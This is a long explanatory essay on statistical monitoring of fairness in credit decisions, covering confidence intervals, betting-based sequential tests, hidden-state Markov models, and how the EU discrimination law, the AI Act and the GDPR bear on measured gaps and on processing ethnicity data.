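The bank in the lending example had 1,000 applicants from group A and 200 from group B, and a parity gap of 10 points. By the same method, the error is 15.1 points, so the interval runs from −5.1 to 25.1 and the monitor can't determine whether group B is at a disadvantage. The equal opportunity gap covers only the applicants who would repay, 400 in group A and 60 in group B. Even if the bank knew who they were, the error would be 26.5 points.

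Much of this uncertainty comes from the method, as the comparison below shows. All four rows use a single moment and 95% confidence.

| How the monitor combines the groups | Error in the lending example | Decisions needed for ±5 points if one group is 5% of applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Separate intervals, each with half of δ | 15.1 points | 26,500 |
| Pairs, with one applicant from each group | 19.2 points | 59,000 |
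| One interval, treating the groups as independent | 10.5 points | 15,500 |
| Textbook approximation, with acceptance rates of 30% and 20% | 6.2 points | 5,300 |

Henzinger and colleagues pair decisions from the two groups in order, subtract group B's decision from group A's in each pair, and calculate one interval for the average difference. They say this is always at least as accurate as Albarghouthi and Vinitsky's separate intervals, but they tested it on sums in which every term had the same number of observations. With 1,000 applicants in one group and 200 in the other, 800 applicants have no partner and the monitor can't use them. Pairing is worse than using separate intervals when the smaller group is less than about 70% of the size of the larger.

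The third row follows a suggestion from Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2023) in *Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties*, a paper on populations that change in response to decisions. A single interval for both groups can be narrower than the sum of two separate intervals, because two independent errors are rarely at their largest in opposite directions at once.

The textbook interval uses the observed acceptance rates and assumes that errors follow a bell curve, so it is only approximately right. The other three intervals are valid for any number of applicants and any acceptance rate, but they are much wider. A textbook result of 10 ± 6.2 points would persuade most statisticians that something is wrong, while the same data would be inconclusive under all three monitors with proven bounds. A bank that waits for a proven interval to exclude zero will therefore often act late,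 and it would be sensible to investigate well before then.

Gaps are hardest to measure for small groups. Women over 50 from an ethnic minority that makes up 5% of applicants might be 1% of the total. Comparing them with everyone else to within 5 points, using a separate interval for each group, would take about 106,000 decisions. At 1,000 applications a month, that is nearly nine years, by which time the bank would probably have replaced its model.

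Monitoring more groups at once only slowly increases the number of decisions needed from each group. If the bank splits δ among 30 combinations of sex, age and ethnic origin, each group needs about 5,700 decisions instead of 3,500, because δ appears inside a logarithm. The main obstacle is that some of the 30 groups will have very few applicants. For those groups, checking individual decisions may be the only kind of monitoring that can produce a warning in time.

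### Betting against the system

Chugg and colleagues take a different approach that usually needs less data. Imagine a sceptic who starts with €1 and bets that the system treats the groups differently. For each pair of applicants, one from each group, she chooses a stake λ before seeing the decisions. Her wealth K then changes according to

K_t = K_{t−1} · (1 + λ_t · (Ŷ_A − Ŷ_B))

where Ŷ is 1 for an acceptance and 0 for a rejection. If the two acceptance rates are equal, her expected wealth stays at €1 however she chooses her stakes. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of her wealth *ever* reaching 1/α is at most α. With α = 0.05, the monitor raises an alarm when she has €20. Since the guarantee covers every moment, she can check her wealth after each pair.

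In the lending example, suppose she always stakes 20% of her wealth on group A. Her wealth rises by a fifth when the bank accepts the applicant from A and rejects the one from B, which happens in 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of pairs. It falls by a fifth when the bank rejects the applicant from A and accepts the one from B, which happens in 0.7 × 0.2 = 14% of pairs. In the remaining 62%, both applicants get the same decision and her wealth stays the same. At these rates, she would typically reach €20 after about 240 pairs. The separate intervals need about 880 applicants per group to distinguish a 10-point gap from zero, even if they are checked only once. With only 200 applicants from group B, she would typically have about €12, which is some evidence of a gap but not enough for an alarm.

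The example makes the method look somewhat better than it would in practice, because the stake was close to ideal and on the right group. A real monitor has to learn both. Chugg and colleagues' version starts with a stake of zero and adjusts it after each pair, up to half of the sceptic's wealth in either direction. If several applicants from one group arrive for each one from the other, the monitor can bet on their average instead of discarding the extra applicants. It can also correct for data that over-represent some kinds of people, for instance because the bank collected them for another purpose, although this slows detection.

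For a true gap of Δ, Chugg and colleagues prove that the expected number of pairs before an alarm is at most of the order of

(1/Δ²) · ln(1/(Δ²α))

so halving the gap makes the wait a little more than four times as long. In tests on credit, census and insurance records, the betting monitor kept to its intended false-alarm rate. It almost always detected unfairness sooner than conventional tests with the same rate of false alarms.

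Most banks would want to tolerate a small gap. The sceptic can then split her money between two bets, one that group A's advantage exceeds the tolerance and one that group B's does. The monitor raises an alarm if either half grows to 2/α times its starting amount, which for α = 0.05 means from €0.50 to €20. The formula then uses the gap minus the tolerance in place of the gap, so with a tolerance of 5 points, the bound for a gap of 6 points is more than 25 times as long as for a gap of 10.

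Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, show what this means in practice. Their test also accumulates evidence decision by decision, but it compares how well "within tolerance" and "outside tolerance" explain the data. They applied it to models that predict income from census records, with a tolerance of 5 points between men and women and a maximum of 4,000 decisions, and ran it 20 times on each model:

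- With a parity gap of 17 points, the test found a violation after about 190 decisions on average.
- With a parity gap of 9 points, it took about 2,300, and a quarter of the runs ended without a verdict.
- With an equal opportunity gap of 7.5 points, 80% of the runs ended without a verdict.

In the last case, a conventional test that used every available record was right each time, but the researchers had calculated the correct answer from those same records, so it could hardly have been wrong. The sequential test's own thresholds have no proven error rate, and in one case it flagged a model as unfair in 2 of the 20 runs even though the model's equal opportunity gap was under 1 point. Using the model's raw scores instead of its decisions cut the 2,300 to about 700. That could help a bank that has access to the scores, but the test then measures the gap in scores, which may differ from the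 gap in acceptances.

Tests like these show whether a gap exists but not how large it is. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (2026) describes how bets can also produce an interval, in its case for audits of data labels. For every possible value of the quantity, the method runs one bet that the truth is higher and another that it is lower. The interval consists of the values for which neither bet has reached 2/α. With probability at least 1 − α, it contains the true value at all times. For a monitor that staff consult daily, this interval seems better than the uniform formula above, because it has the same guarantee and the bets can adapt to the acceptance rates in the data.

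### Full history or a sliding window

A monitor that averages over its whole history reacts slowly to change. Suppose the two groups apply in equal numbers, and the bank makes 10,000 decisions with no gap. It then updates its model, and the next 1,000 decisions have a 10-point gap. The average over all 11,000 is

(10,000 × 0 + 1,000 × 10) / 11,000 ≈ 0.9 points

A monitor with a tolerance of 5 points would report nothing unusual. The average is correct for the past two models combined, but the bank wants to know about the current one. Cano and colleagues call the first measure "bias fairness", which averages the underlying rates over the whole sequence, and the second "current fairness", which concerns only the latest rate.

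A monitor can instead use only the most recent decisions. A window of the last 1,000 would estimate the gap at the full 10 points, but with 500 applicants per group, the error from separate intervals is 13.2 points. After 1,000 unfair decisions, the full history gives 0.9 ± 4.0 points and the window gives 10 ± 13.2, so neither can show that there is a gap.

If the gap stays at 10 points, the interval from a window of 1,750 decisions would exclude zero once the window contained only decisions by the new model. The interval from the full history would exclude zero only after about 5,150 of the new model's decisions. A longer window would detect smaller gaps but take longer to fill with new decisions, so the bank has to decide in advance which gaps matter most. It could run several windows alongside the full history with almost no extra computing, provided it divided δ among them. Cano and colleagues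 suggest studying a gradual version, in which each decision counts for less as it gets older.

The betting monitor can handle change without a window. Chugg and colleagues prove that if a gap opens after n fair pairs and never closes, the expected time to an alarm is of the order of n plus the usual waiting time. This result holds only up to a constant factor, so it doesn't rule out a delay proportional to n, and a system with a long fair history might still take a long time to set off an alarm. If the gap opens for a while and then closes, an alarm isn't guaranteed, although a large enough gap will usually trigger one.

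### When one event affects the next

So far, each decision has been like a separate coin toss. Henzinger and colleagues use Markov chains to describe processes with more structure. A Markov chain moves from state to state, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current one. In their lending example, the process moves from a starting state to an applicant from one of two groups, then to a loan or a refusal. If the bank grants the loan, the next state is repayment or default. After that, the process returns to the start.

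If the monitor can see every state, it can reduce the chain to coin tosses. After each visit to a given state, it records 1 if a particular state follows and 0 if another does. In the sequence 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 3, for example, state 1 is followed by 2, 1 and 2, so the record for "1 then 2" is 1, 0, 1. The chance of moving from 1 to 2 is the same on every visit to state 1, whatever happened earlier, so the entries are independent and the simple error formula applies. When a measure multiplies two probabilities from the same state, the monitor takes the two values from different visits to keep them independent. It stores only counts, because the order of the tosses carries no information.

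Henzinger and colleagues tried this on three simulations, with pointwise intervals at 95% confidence:

| Simulation | Measure | Time per update | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased bank | Demographic parity | 13.0 microseconds | 15 |
| Fair bank | Equal opportunity | 21.6 microseconds | 29 |
| College admissions | Social burden | 53.8 microseconds | 46 |

"Social burden" is the average amount that truly qualified students spend, for example on private tuition, to reach the college's cutoff grade. In all three simulations, the intervals, averaged over ten runs, were centred on the true value. The experiments ran on a 2017 laptop, so computing power is not an obstacle. They are weaker evidence that the monitor would be accurate in a real bank, because the researchers built the simulations to satisfy its assumptions.

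### What hidden states cost

A monitor often can't observe everything that affects a decision. It may receive an applicant's group but not their credit score. The sequence of groups and decisions is then not a Markov chain, even if the full process is, and the simple monitor's results can be badly wrong.

Cano and colleagues illustrate this with two coins, one that lands heads 90% of the time and one that does so 10% of the time. Somebody tosses one coin for a long stretch, then switches to the other, and keeps alternating. In the long run, half of the tosses are heads. But if the chance of a switch is 1 in 10,000 at each toss, a monitor that has recorded 1,000 tosses has probably observed only one coin. It may report 90% heads, give or take 4 points, when the long-run rate is 50%. A bank could produce the same pattern by alternating between strict and generous lending policies that the monitor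 cannot detect.

To deal with hidden states, Henzinger and colleagues add two assumptions:

- **The process has settled down.** The proportion of time it spends in each state must already have reached its long-run value, a condition called stationarity. They think this is reasonable for a system that has been running for a long time.
- **Somebody knows an upper limit on its mixing time.** This is roughly how many steps the process takes to "forget" where it started. With the two coins, a process that rarely switches has a long mixing time.

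For a measure that looks at one observation at a time and ranges from 0 to 1, the pointwise error becomes

ε = √(9 · τ · ln(2/δ) / 2t)

where τ is the limit on the mixing time. Compared with the simple monitor, the amount of data needed for a given error is 9τ times as large.

In the hidden version of the lending simulation, the process had 171 states, and the monitor observed only groups and decisions. The researchers used a conservative upper bound of about 170,590 steps for the mixing time. After some 700 million steps, the monitor's best estimate had almost settled on the true value, but its interval still ran from −1 to 1, which covers every possible gap. Reducing the error for demographic parity to 0.1 would have taken about a trillion observations. The paper's graph of a narrowing interval is a projection of what would have happened if the monitor had kept running.

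They also tried an easier measure, which compares the chance that an applicant is both in group A and accepted with the same chance for group B. It needed fewer observations, about 4 billion, because it avoids dividing one uncertain number by another. But it mostly reflects the sizes of the groups. In the bank example, 25% of all applicants are accepted members of group A and 3.3% are accepted members of group B, a difference of 21.7 points. If the bank accepted 30% of each group, the difference would still be 20 points.

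Much of the problem comes from the cautious limit on the mixing time. In a smaller simulation, a random walk between the corners of a cube, the researchers had both a cautious limit of 205 steps and a sharp one of 7.5. The sharp limit made the intervals about five times narrower. But a real bank would struggle to find any limit it could defend, since the mixing time depends on the hidden states. This undermines the monitors' main attraction, that they are supposed to work without knowledge of the system. For now, a bank would do better to record the missing information, such as credit scores, than to rely on a monitor for hidden states.

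### Why long-run fairness needs assumptions

Cano and colleagues prove that no formula can support claims about the long run without assumptions. In the lending example, suppose one system rejects every applicant from group B forever, and another rejects the first k and then accepts all the rest. Both systems make the same decisions on the first k applicants from group B, but their long-run acceptance rates for the group are 0% and 100%.

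However many rejections the monitor has recorded, it cannot distinguish the two systems, because k might be larger than the number of decisions so far. An interval that is correct for both systems must include 0% and 100%, and therefore everything in between, which makes it useless.

Real systems are rarely this extreme, but in practice k could be the day a bank installs a new model or a recession changes who applies. The formulas for a constant acceptance rate do not cover what happens after that day. If the bank knows that such a change has happened, it should start a new count for the new conditions and keep the old one as a record of how it treated earlier applicants.

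## Why a measured gap is not yet discrimination in law

Suppose the bank has collected enough decisions for a narrow interval, and the monitor estimates the bank's parity gap at between 8 and 12 points. The bank now knows that it accepts applicants from group B less often, but not whether it has broken discrimination law. Some legal scholars think no monitor could determine that.

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, is the best-known argument for this view. They examined how the EU's Court of Justice and national courts decide discrimination cases, and found that judges settle most of the important questions case by case: whom to compare, how serious a disadvantage has to be, and which evidence counts. They call this "contextual equality" and consider it deliberate, since EU directives set general minimum standards and leave courts that know the local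 circumstances to apply them.

Whether a measured gap is discrimination in law often depends on facts that are not in a monitor's data, such as why fewer people from one group qualify for a loan, or whether the bank had another way to limit defaults. A developer who builds a fixed limit into a monitor is therefore deciding in advance, for every case, a question that belongs to a judge. Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* that a developer who asks what value a fairness metric must have to comply with the law will usually hear some version of "it depends".

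### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating one person less favourably than another in a comparable situation on grounds of a protected characteristic. It requires no intent to discriminate, and the law allows only a few exceptions. If the bank's model took points off an applicant for being a woman, that one case could be enough to establish direct discrimination. If the women who applied had stronger finances than the men, the bank could accept 30% of each group and still be discriminating against the women. A monitor that compared acceptance rates would find no gap.

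Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule or practice puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and has no objective justification. Weerts and colleagues give the example of a police force that required all applicants to be at least 1.70 metres tall, which excluded far more women than men. A gap between groups can help reveal this kind of discrimination.

The boundary between direct and indirect discrimination is uncertain. The Court of Justice has treated a decision based on pregnancy as direct sex discrimination, because pregnancy is inseparable from sex. It did not accept the same argument about country of birth and ethnic origin when a Danish lender asked for extra identification from a customer born outside the EU. Amazon developed a CV-screening tool that marked applicants down for having attended a women's college, though the company said it never used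 the tool. Weerts and colleagues think a court could treat such a case as either direct or indirect discrimination. An employer can justify indirect discrimination much more easily, but the monitor would report the same gap in both cases.

The law also protects different characteristics in different areas. In employment, EU directives cover ethnic origin, sex, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. For goods and services, including loans, they cover only ethnic origin and sex, although national law may go further. A 10-point gap between younger and older applicants could therefore be a problem under EU law for an employer but not for a bank.

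### Choosing the comparison

A claim of indirect discrimination needs a comparator, meaning people in a similar situation whom the disputed rule affects less. Wachter and colleagues explain that the choice of comparator depends partly on the rule's reach. If someone challenges a global company's hiring software, the relevant population might be everyone who could have applied, everyone who did, or only applicants with the minimum qualifications.

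The choice of comparison can change the result considerably. In the lending example, group B's acceptance rate was 0.67 times group A's among all applicants, but 0.83 times group A's among people who would repay. Both figures are correct, and the monitor cannot determine which comparison a court would prefer.

Courts also differ on how concrete the comparison has to be. In the Danish case, the Court of Justice rejected a general comparison between people of "Danish ethnicity" and everyone else, because a country of birth does not correspond to a single ethnic origin. A bank that used country of birth in place of missing ethnicity data might therefore measure a real gap that proved little in court. But in another case, the Court did not require proof that anyone had lost a job because an employer had indicated that it would not hire immigrants. A monitor of applications would not have helped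 in that case, as with targeted job advertisements.

Discrimination is also harder to establish when it depends on a combination of characteristics. In *Parris*, a case about a survivor's pension, the Court held that a rule could not discriminate through the combined effect of age and sexual orientation if it did not discriminate on either ground alone. A monitor might detect that a bank treats women from an ethnic minority badly, even though the gaps for women and for the minority as a whole are small. That finding could have little legal weight, which seems to be a weakness of the law rather than of the monitor.

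### No fixed threshold

Courts usually describe a sufficient disadvantage in words such as "considerably more" or "far more". Wachter and colleagues and Weerts and colleagues report some of the rare cases in which they have used numbers:

| Case | Evidence | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| *Rinner-Kühn* | 89% of those affected were women | Enough to infer discrimination |
| *Schönheit and Becker* | 87.9% of part-time workers were women | Enough for an initial case |
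| *Gerster* | 87% of part-time workers were women | Enough for an initial case |
| *Elbal Moreno* | 80% of those affected were women | Enough |
| *Nolte* | 60% of those affected were women | Probably not enough, in the view of the Court's adviser |
| *Seymour-Smith* | 68.9% of women and 77.4% of men met the requirement | Apparently not enough |

The 80% in this table is not a suitable threshold for a monitor, because most of the figures describe the make-up of the affected group, which depends on how many people of each kind there are. The bank in the lending example rejected 860 people, of whom 160, or 19%, came from group B. If it had rejected all 200 applicants from group B, they would still have made up only 22% of those rejected.

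The gap in *Seymour-Smith* also looks larger when failure rates are compared instead of pass rates. Women were 0.89 times as likely as men to meet the requirement, which sounds close to equal, but 1.38 times as likely to fail it.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), US enforcement agencies will generally treat a hiring selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. If the bank's applicants had been applying for jobs, the ratio of 0.67 would have counted against the bank. Raghavan and Kim point out that many efforts to make algorithms fair refer to this rule as a measure of legal compliance. But even in the US it is only a rule of thumb, since smaller differences can count if they are both statistically and practically significant.

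The rule's future is also in doubt. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a US Justice Department opinion, calls the guidelines that contain the rule unconstitutional. It argues that they make employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent, and so push them to make decisions based on race. The agency that enforces employment discrimination law plans to rescind its interpretive parts of the guidelines. According to the National Law Review, the agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. None seems to have appeared by early December.

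A fixed limit can also encourage the wrong remedy. The bank could close its parity gap by accepting 200 people from group A instead of 300, without giving any more loans to group B. A monitor that tracks only the gap would show an improvement. Weerts and colleagues note that such levelling down is contrary to the Court of Justice's case law, which requires giving the disadvantaged group the advantages that the favoured group has.

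The Court distinguishes chance or short-term differences from significant ones, and has accepted that a smaller disparity may be enough if it is persistent and relatively constant over a long period. A monitor's records can show this persistence, which a one-off audit cannot do.

### Objective justification

Once a claimant has shown enough for a court to presume discrimination, the burden of proof moves to the organisation. The organisation can defend an indirectly discriminatory practice by showing that the practice serves a legitimate aim through appropriate and necessary means.

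Suppose the bank rejects anyone who has spent less than two years in their current job, and this excludes more women than men because more women have recently returned from a career break. Limiting defaults is a legitimate aim, but the rule is appropriate only if a short time in a job predicts default. The rule is not necessary if the bank could predict defaults equally well from an applicant's whole work history with less harm to women, and the bank would then have to use that method instead. The monitor would measure the same gap whether or not the rule was appropriate and necessary.

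Organisations that use AI will probably argue that their model is accurate. Weerts and colleagues cite scholars who expect most cases of indirect discrimination by machine-learning systems to pass this test. Weerts and colleagues are more sceptical, because accuracy on old records proves little if biased decisions shaped those records or if the applicants have since changed. A monitor could help by checking whether the model still predicts as well as its developer claimed, at least for applicants whose outcomes the bank can observe.

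Existing inequality between the groups can matter as well. One case concerned a cut to large pensions that affected mostly men. The Court's Advocate General, who gives an independent opinion before the judges decide, thought the imbalance reflected men's existing advantages in pay and management jobs. She thought the cut needed less justification because it did not worsen economic inequality between the sexes. A monitor that allows a gap of 5 points in either direction cannot distinguish a gap that worsens existing inequality from one that does not.

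### Two departments and one misleading gap

Conditional demographic parity tries to build some of this legal reasoning into a formula. It compares groups only among people who share some characteristic S that might justify a difference:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A, S = s) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B, S = s), for every value s

For example, take an employer with two departments, each of which accepts the same proportion of applicants from both groups.

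| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share applying to the first department, which accepts 60% | 80% | 20% |
| Share applying to the second department, which accepts 20% | 20% | 80% |
| Overall acceptance rate | 52% | 28% |

Group A's overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 20% = 52%, and group B's is 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28%. A monitor of the whole company would report a gap of 24 points, while a monitor in either department would report none. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within its parts. Even if each department accepted group B at a rate 2 points higher than group A, group B's overall rate would still be only 30%.

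The overall gap could reasonably be dismissed as an illusion if applicants chose their department freely and the second department had fewer places per applicant. But if the company's recruiters steered group B towards the second department, the overall gap would be the better evidence. The statistics are identical in both situations, so someone has to find out how people came to apply where they did.

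Choosing S therefore means deciding what can justify a difference. If the bank compares only people with the same past salary, it may hide the effects of unequal pay. Adding enough variables to S can remove the measured gap for almost any system. A model that does not use group membership, and always gives the same output for the same input, will treat two people with identical data identically. If S includes everything the model uses, the gap is therefore zero, even if the model relies heavily on a stand-in for ethnic origin.

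Conditioning on more characteristics also requires more data. A 5-point margin in the first department requires 3,500 applicants from group B. Only a fifth of group B applies there, so the monitor would need about 17,500 group B applicants in total.

### Why the measures conflict

When the groups differ in the share of people who would repay, a bank cannot avoid these choices by satisfying every fairness measure at once unless its predictions are perfect.

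Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who would repay. The true positive rate (TPR) is the acceptance rate among people who would repay, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the acceptance rate among those who would not. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of accepted applicants who repay.

As a share of the whole group, accepted repayers are p · TPR. For every accepted repayer, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV accepted non-repayers. Multiplying the two and dividing by 1 − p, the share of non-repayers in the group, gives

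FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose PPV is 0.7 and TPR is 0.6 in both groups:

| | Group with p = 0.5 | Group with p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers per 1,000 applicants | 500 | 300 |
| Accepted repayers | 300 | 180 |
| Accepted non-repayers | 129 | 77 |
| False positive rate | 26% | 11% |
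| Overall acceptance rate | 43% | 26% |

An applicant who would not repay is more than twice as likely to get a loan if they belong to the first group rather than the second. The bank could satisfy equalized odds by reducing the first group's false positive rate to 11% while keeping its true positive rate at 60%. But about 84% of the people it accepted from the first group would then repay, compared with 70% from the second, so accepted applicants from the two groups would no longer be equally likely to repay.

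ProPublica found that the COMPAS risk tool had different false positive rates for two groups. The formula shows how such a gap can arise even if a high-risk rating is equally reliable for both groups, but it does not show that the gap is acceptable.

Weerts and colleagues trace the conflict to different assumptions about what can justify a disparity. Under equalized odds, but not demographic parity, a person's ability to repay can justify a different decision, even if past discrimination affected that ability. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, recommend "bias transforming" measures, which do not take existing inequality as an acceptable starting point. These measures fit the aims of EU law but are harder to apply to loans than to jobs, because a loan that someone cannot repay may leave them worse off.

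### What the AI Act leaves to older law

The AI Act does not settle which measure to use. Meding (2025), in *It's complicated*, argues that the Act's main rules on discrimination by high-risk systems concern the data that go into them. Article 10 requires training, validation and testing data to be examined for biases likely to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law, but the Act never defines "bias". The main explicit rule on biased outputs, in Article 15, covers systems that keep learning while in use, where biased outputs could influence later inputs. Meding concludes that older discrimination law may still govern the results of an ordinary scoring model that does not keep learning.

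The line between inputs and outputs is somewhat blurred. Meding acknowledges that providers must also look for foreseeable risks to fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and that their technical documentation must include metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts. It would be hard to do this well without looking at the system's decisions. But the Act does not specify a metric or an acceptable value. Technical standards may add detail, but Meding warns that they could create a false sense of safety, and that a provider's own tests may not suit the setting where a customer uses the system.

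### The reply from people who build monitors

People who build monitors can answer that somebody always has to decide what counts as fair, and that it is better to decide openly. A fairness contract or a 5-point tolerance is written down, so a regulator or a rejected applicant's lawyer can challenge it, whereas a loan officer's idea of a similar applicant may exist only in the officer's head. Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, criticise the Act for lacking quantifiable fairness metrics, which they say creates a liability risk that would deter investment. They propose a public dashboard on which organisations display their chosen measures, with mandatory audits.

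Courts also accept statistics as evidence, although EU courts have not used them often. Wachter and colleagues expect statistics to become more important, because a person rejected by an algorithm usually can't see how it treated anyone else. They propose a standard measure, conditional demographic disparity, which compares groups within categories of similar people. They want to make the procedure for assessing evidence consistent while leaving judges to interpret it. Despite the title of their paper, *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, measurement can be automated, and they want more of it.

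Openness does not help much, however, if the organisation can choose the most flattering measure, which Meding calls "fairness hacking". The bank in the last table could truthfully report an equal opportunity gap of zero and equal repayment rates among the people it accepted, without mentioning that it accepted 43% of one group and 26% of the other. There is also an old worry that statistics in court become a "battle of numbers" that favours whoever can produce the most convincing ones, which will usually be the bank when the numbers come from a monitor.

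The objection is still right that no threshold, however openly chosen, can decide whether a comparison is appropriate or a disadvantage is justified. An alarm gives the bank a reason to investigate, but the bank cannot use the absence of one as a defence. The monitor should therefore store counts of applications and decisions by group, department and month, so that a judge could compare applicants within each department or over a longer period, even if the bank had never thought of doing so. A log that records only "gap within tolerance" would be of little use for this.

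## Whether the monitor may know who belongs to which group

A bank can count decisions by group only if it knows each applicant's group, and for ethnic origin it usually doesn't. Group monitors are designed on the assumption that the group is known. FairMon, built by Baumeister and colleagues, lets a user write a demographic parity check in one line, but the check needs a yes-or-no value for group membership with every decision. The designers recognise that such data are sensitive but leave formal privacy guarantees to future work.

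### What the GDPR restricts

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as genetic data, biometric data used to identify someone, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

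The GDPR's list of special categories does not include sex, age, language or property, although Article 21 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which Meding quotes, prohibits discrimination on all four grounds. A bank that knows its customers' sex and date of birth can therefore monitor gaps between men and women, or between young and old, under the GDPR's ordinary rules, which still require a legal basis and a stated purpose. It needs a special exception to monitor ethnic origin, the other characteristic that EU directives protect in lending. Employers need an exception for more of their monitoring, because religion and sexual orientation are also special categories and disability usually counts as health data.

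The GDPR may change. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October 2026. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). The final text still had to be negotiated.

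### From Article 10(5) to Article 4a

The GDPR allows exceptions to its ban on processing sensitive personal data for reasons of substantial public interest, if a law provides for them. The AI Act's original Article 10(5) was such a law, but it covered only providers of high-risk systems, so a bank that bought its scoring model could not rely on this provision. The European Union's 2026 Regulation replaced Article 10(5) with a broader Article 4a.

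| | Original Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Who may process the data | Providers | Providers and deployers |
| Which systems | High-risk systems | All AI systems and models |
| How necessary it must be | Strictly necessary | Strictly necessary |
| Whether it adds a duty to look for bias | No, but Article 10(2) already required providers to do so | No, and Article 10(2) still applies to providers of high-risk systems |

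For the newly covered organisations, the bias in question must be likely to affect people's health or safety, harm their fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. Everyone who relies on Article 4a must also meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect the data, including through pseudonymisation.
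- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or has access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed these data and why other data would not do.

The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so a bank does not have to wait for the high-risk duties to begin in December 2027 before using the data. Article 4a permits this use but does not require applicants to state their ethnic origin, so a bank with no record of it still has to find a source.

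### Continuous monitoring or occasional checks

Article 4a mentions neither continuous monitoring nor periodic checks. It allows organisations to process the data "exceptionally" for "bias detection and correction", which sounds more like a time-limited investigation than a program that reads every applicant's ethnic origin for years.

Other parts of the Regulation support monitoring. Deployers often use finished systems, so giving them this permission would make little sense if it ended at release. The Regulation also treats systems whose outputs influence later inputs as a particular concern, and that problem arises mainly in use. The Regulation therefore probably allows continuous monitoring for as long as the organisation can show that occasional checks would miss bias that matters. A lender whose applicants change quickly could show this more easily than one whose applicants and model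 have been stable for years.

Providers of high-risk systems have a weaker case than deployers for using data on group membership in monitoring. Their permission, in the first paragraph of Article 4a, refers to the Act's rules on training, validation and testing data. The second paragraph, which covers deployers, does not refer to those rules. A bank can therefore justify monitoring its own live decisions more easily than its vendor can, and the ban on sharing prevents the bank from sending the vendor its ethnicity data. This is awkward because the Act makes the vendor, as the provider, responsible for post-market monitoring.

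A monitor can track the demographic parity gap despite the deletion rule, by adding each decision to a running count for the applicant's group and then deleting the record of that applicant's group. Once the bank has corrected a bias, it should start a new count anyway. The equal opportunity gap is harder to monitor if data must be deleted quickly, because the bank must keep each borrower's group on file until it knows whether they repaid, which may take years.

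### What the data protection bodies said

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, commented on the Commission's draft in January 2026. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* supported the extension in principle. It acknowledged that processing sensitive data creates risks for the people whose data is used, but also that undetected bias may create a wider risk for everyone the system later assesses.

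The two bodies objected to several details, and legislators accepted some of their points:

- The draft required the processing only to be "necessary", or "necessary and proportionate". The two bodies wanted to keep "strictly necessary", and the final text does.
- They wanted examples of systems outside the high-risk category that would justify using such data. The final text mentions tools that assess applications for public permits and licences.
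- They thought the draft left it unclear whether the newly covered organisations had a duty to look for bias. The final text says they do not.
- For systems that are not high-risk, they wanted to limit the permission to cases where the risk from bias was "sufficiently serious". The final text requires a likely harm but sets no such threshold.

They also stressed that the rest of the GDPR still applies and that data protection authorities should be the main supervisors of this processing. A bank that satisfied the AI Act's regulator could therefore still face questions from its privacy regulator. The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, including on bias detection. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported that the final version could arrive by the end of the year. It would help a great deal if the guidelines clarified whether continuous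 monitoring can be strictly necessary.

### Asking applicants

The simplest way for a bank to learn applicants' ethnic origin is to ask them to state it voluntarily and rely on their explicit consent, which is a separate exception in the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, and it is not if an applicant suspects that refusing will count against them. Applicants can also withdraw consent at any time under Article 7 of the GDPR, as quoted in *Schrems v Meta* (2024), though this does not make earlier processing unlawful.

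Survey answers can bias the estimated acceptance rates because people who answer may differ from people who don't. In the lending example, the bank accepted 40 of group B's 200 applicants. Suppose it surveys them after the decision, and 60% of the accepted applicants answer but only 30% of the rejected ones. It receives 24 answers from accepted applicants and 48 from rejected ones, so group B's acceptance rate appears to be 33% instead of 20%. If half of both the accepted and the rejected applicants in group A answer, that group's rate still appears to be 30%, and group B seems slightly favoured.

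Asking applicants about their ethnic origin before the decision prevents the result from influencing who answers, but people who expect a rejection may still be more reluctant to answer. The bank should at least compare acceptance rates between those who answered and those who did not, which it can do without knowing anybody's ethnic origin.

### Keeping the answers away from the bank

Some applicants would be more willing to state their ethnicity if the bank never saw their answers. *Fairer Machine Learning in the Real World* (Veale and Binns, 2017) suggests that a trusted third party could hold the sensitive data. For example, an equality body could collect applicants' answers directly, receive the bank's decisions under code numbers, and send back only the gap in outcomes between groups. This seems compatible with Article 4a's ban on sharing, because the bank would send out decisions but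 never hold the ethnicity data.

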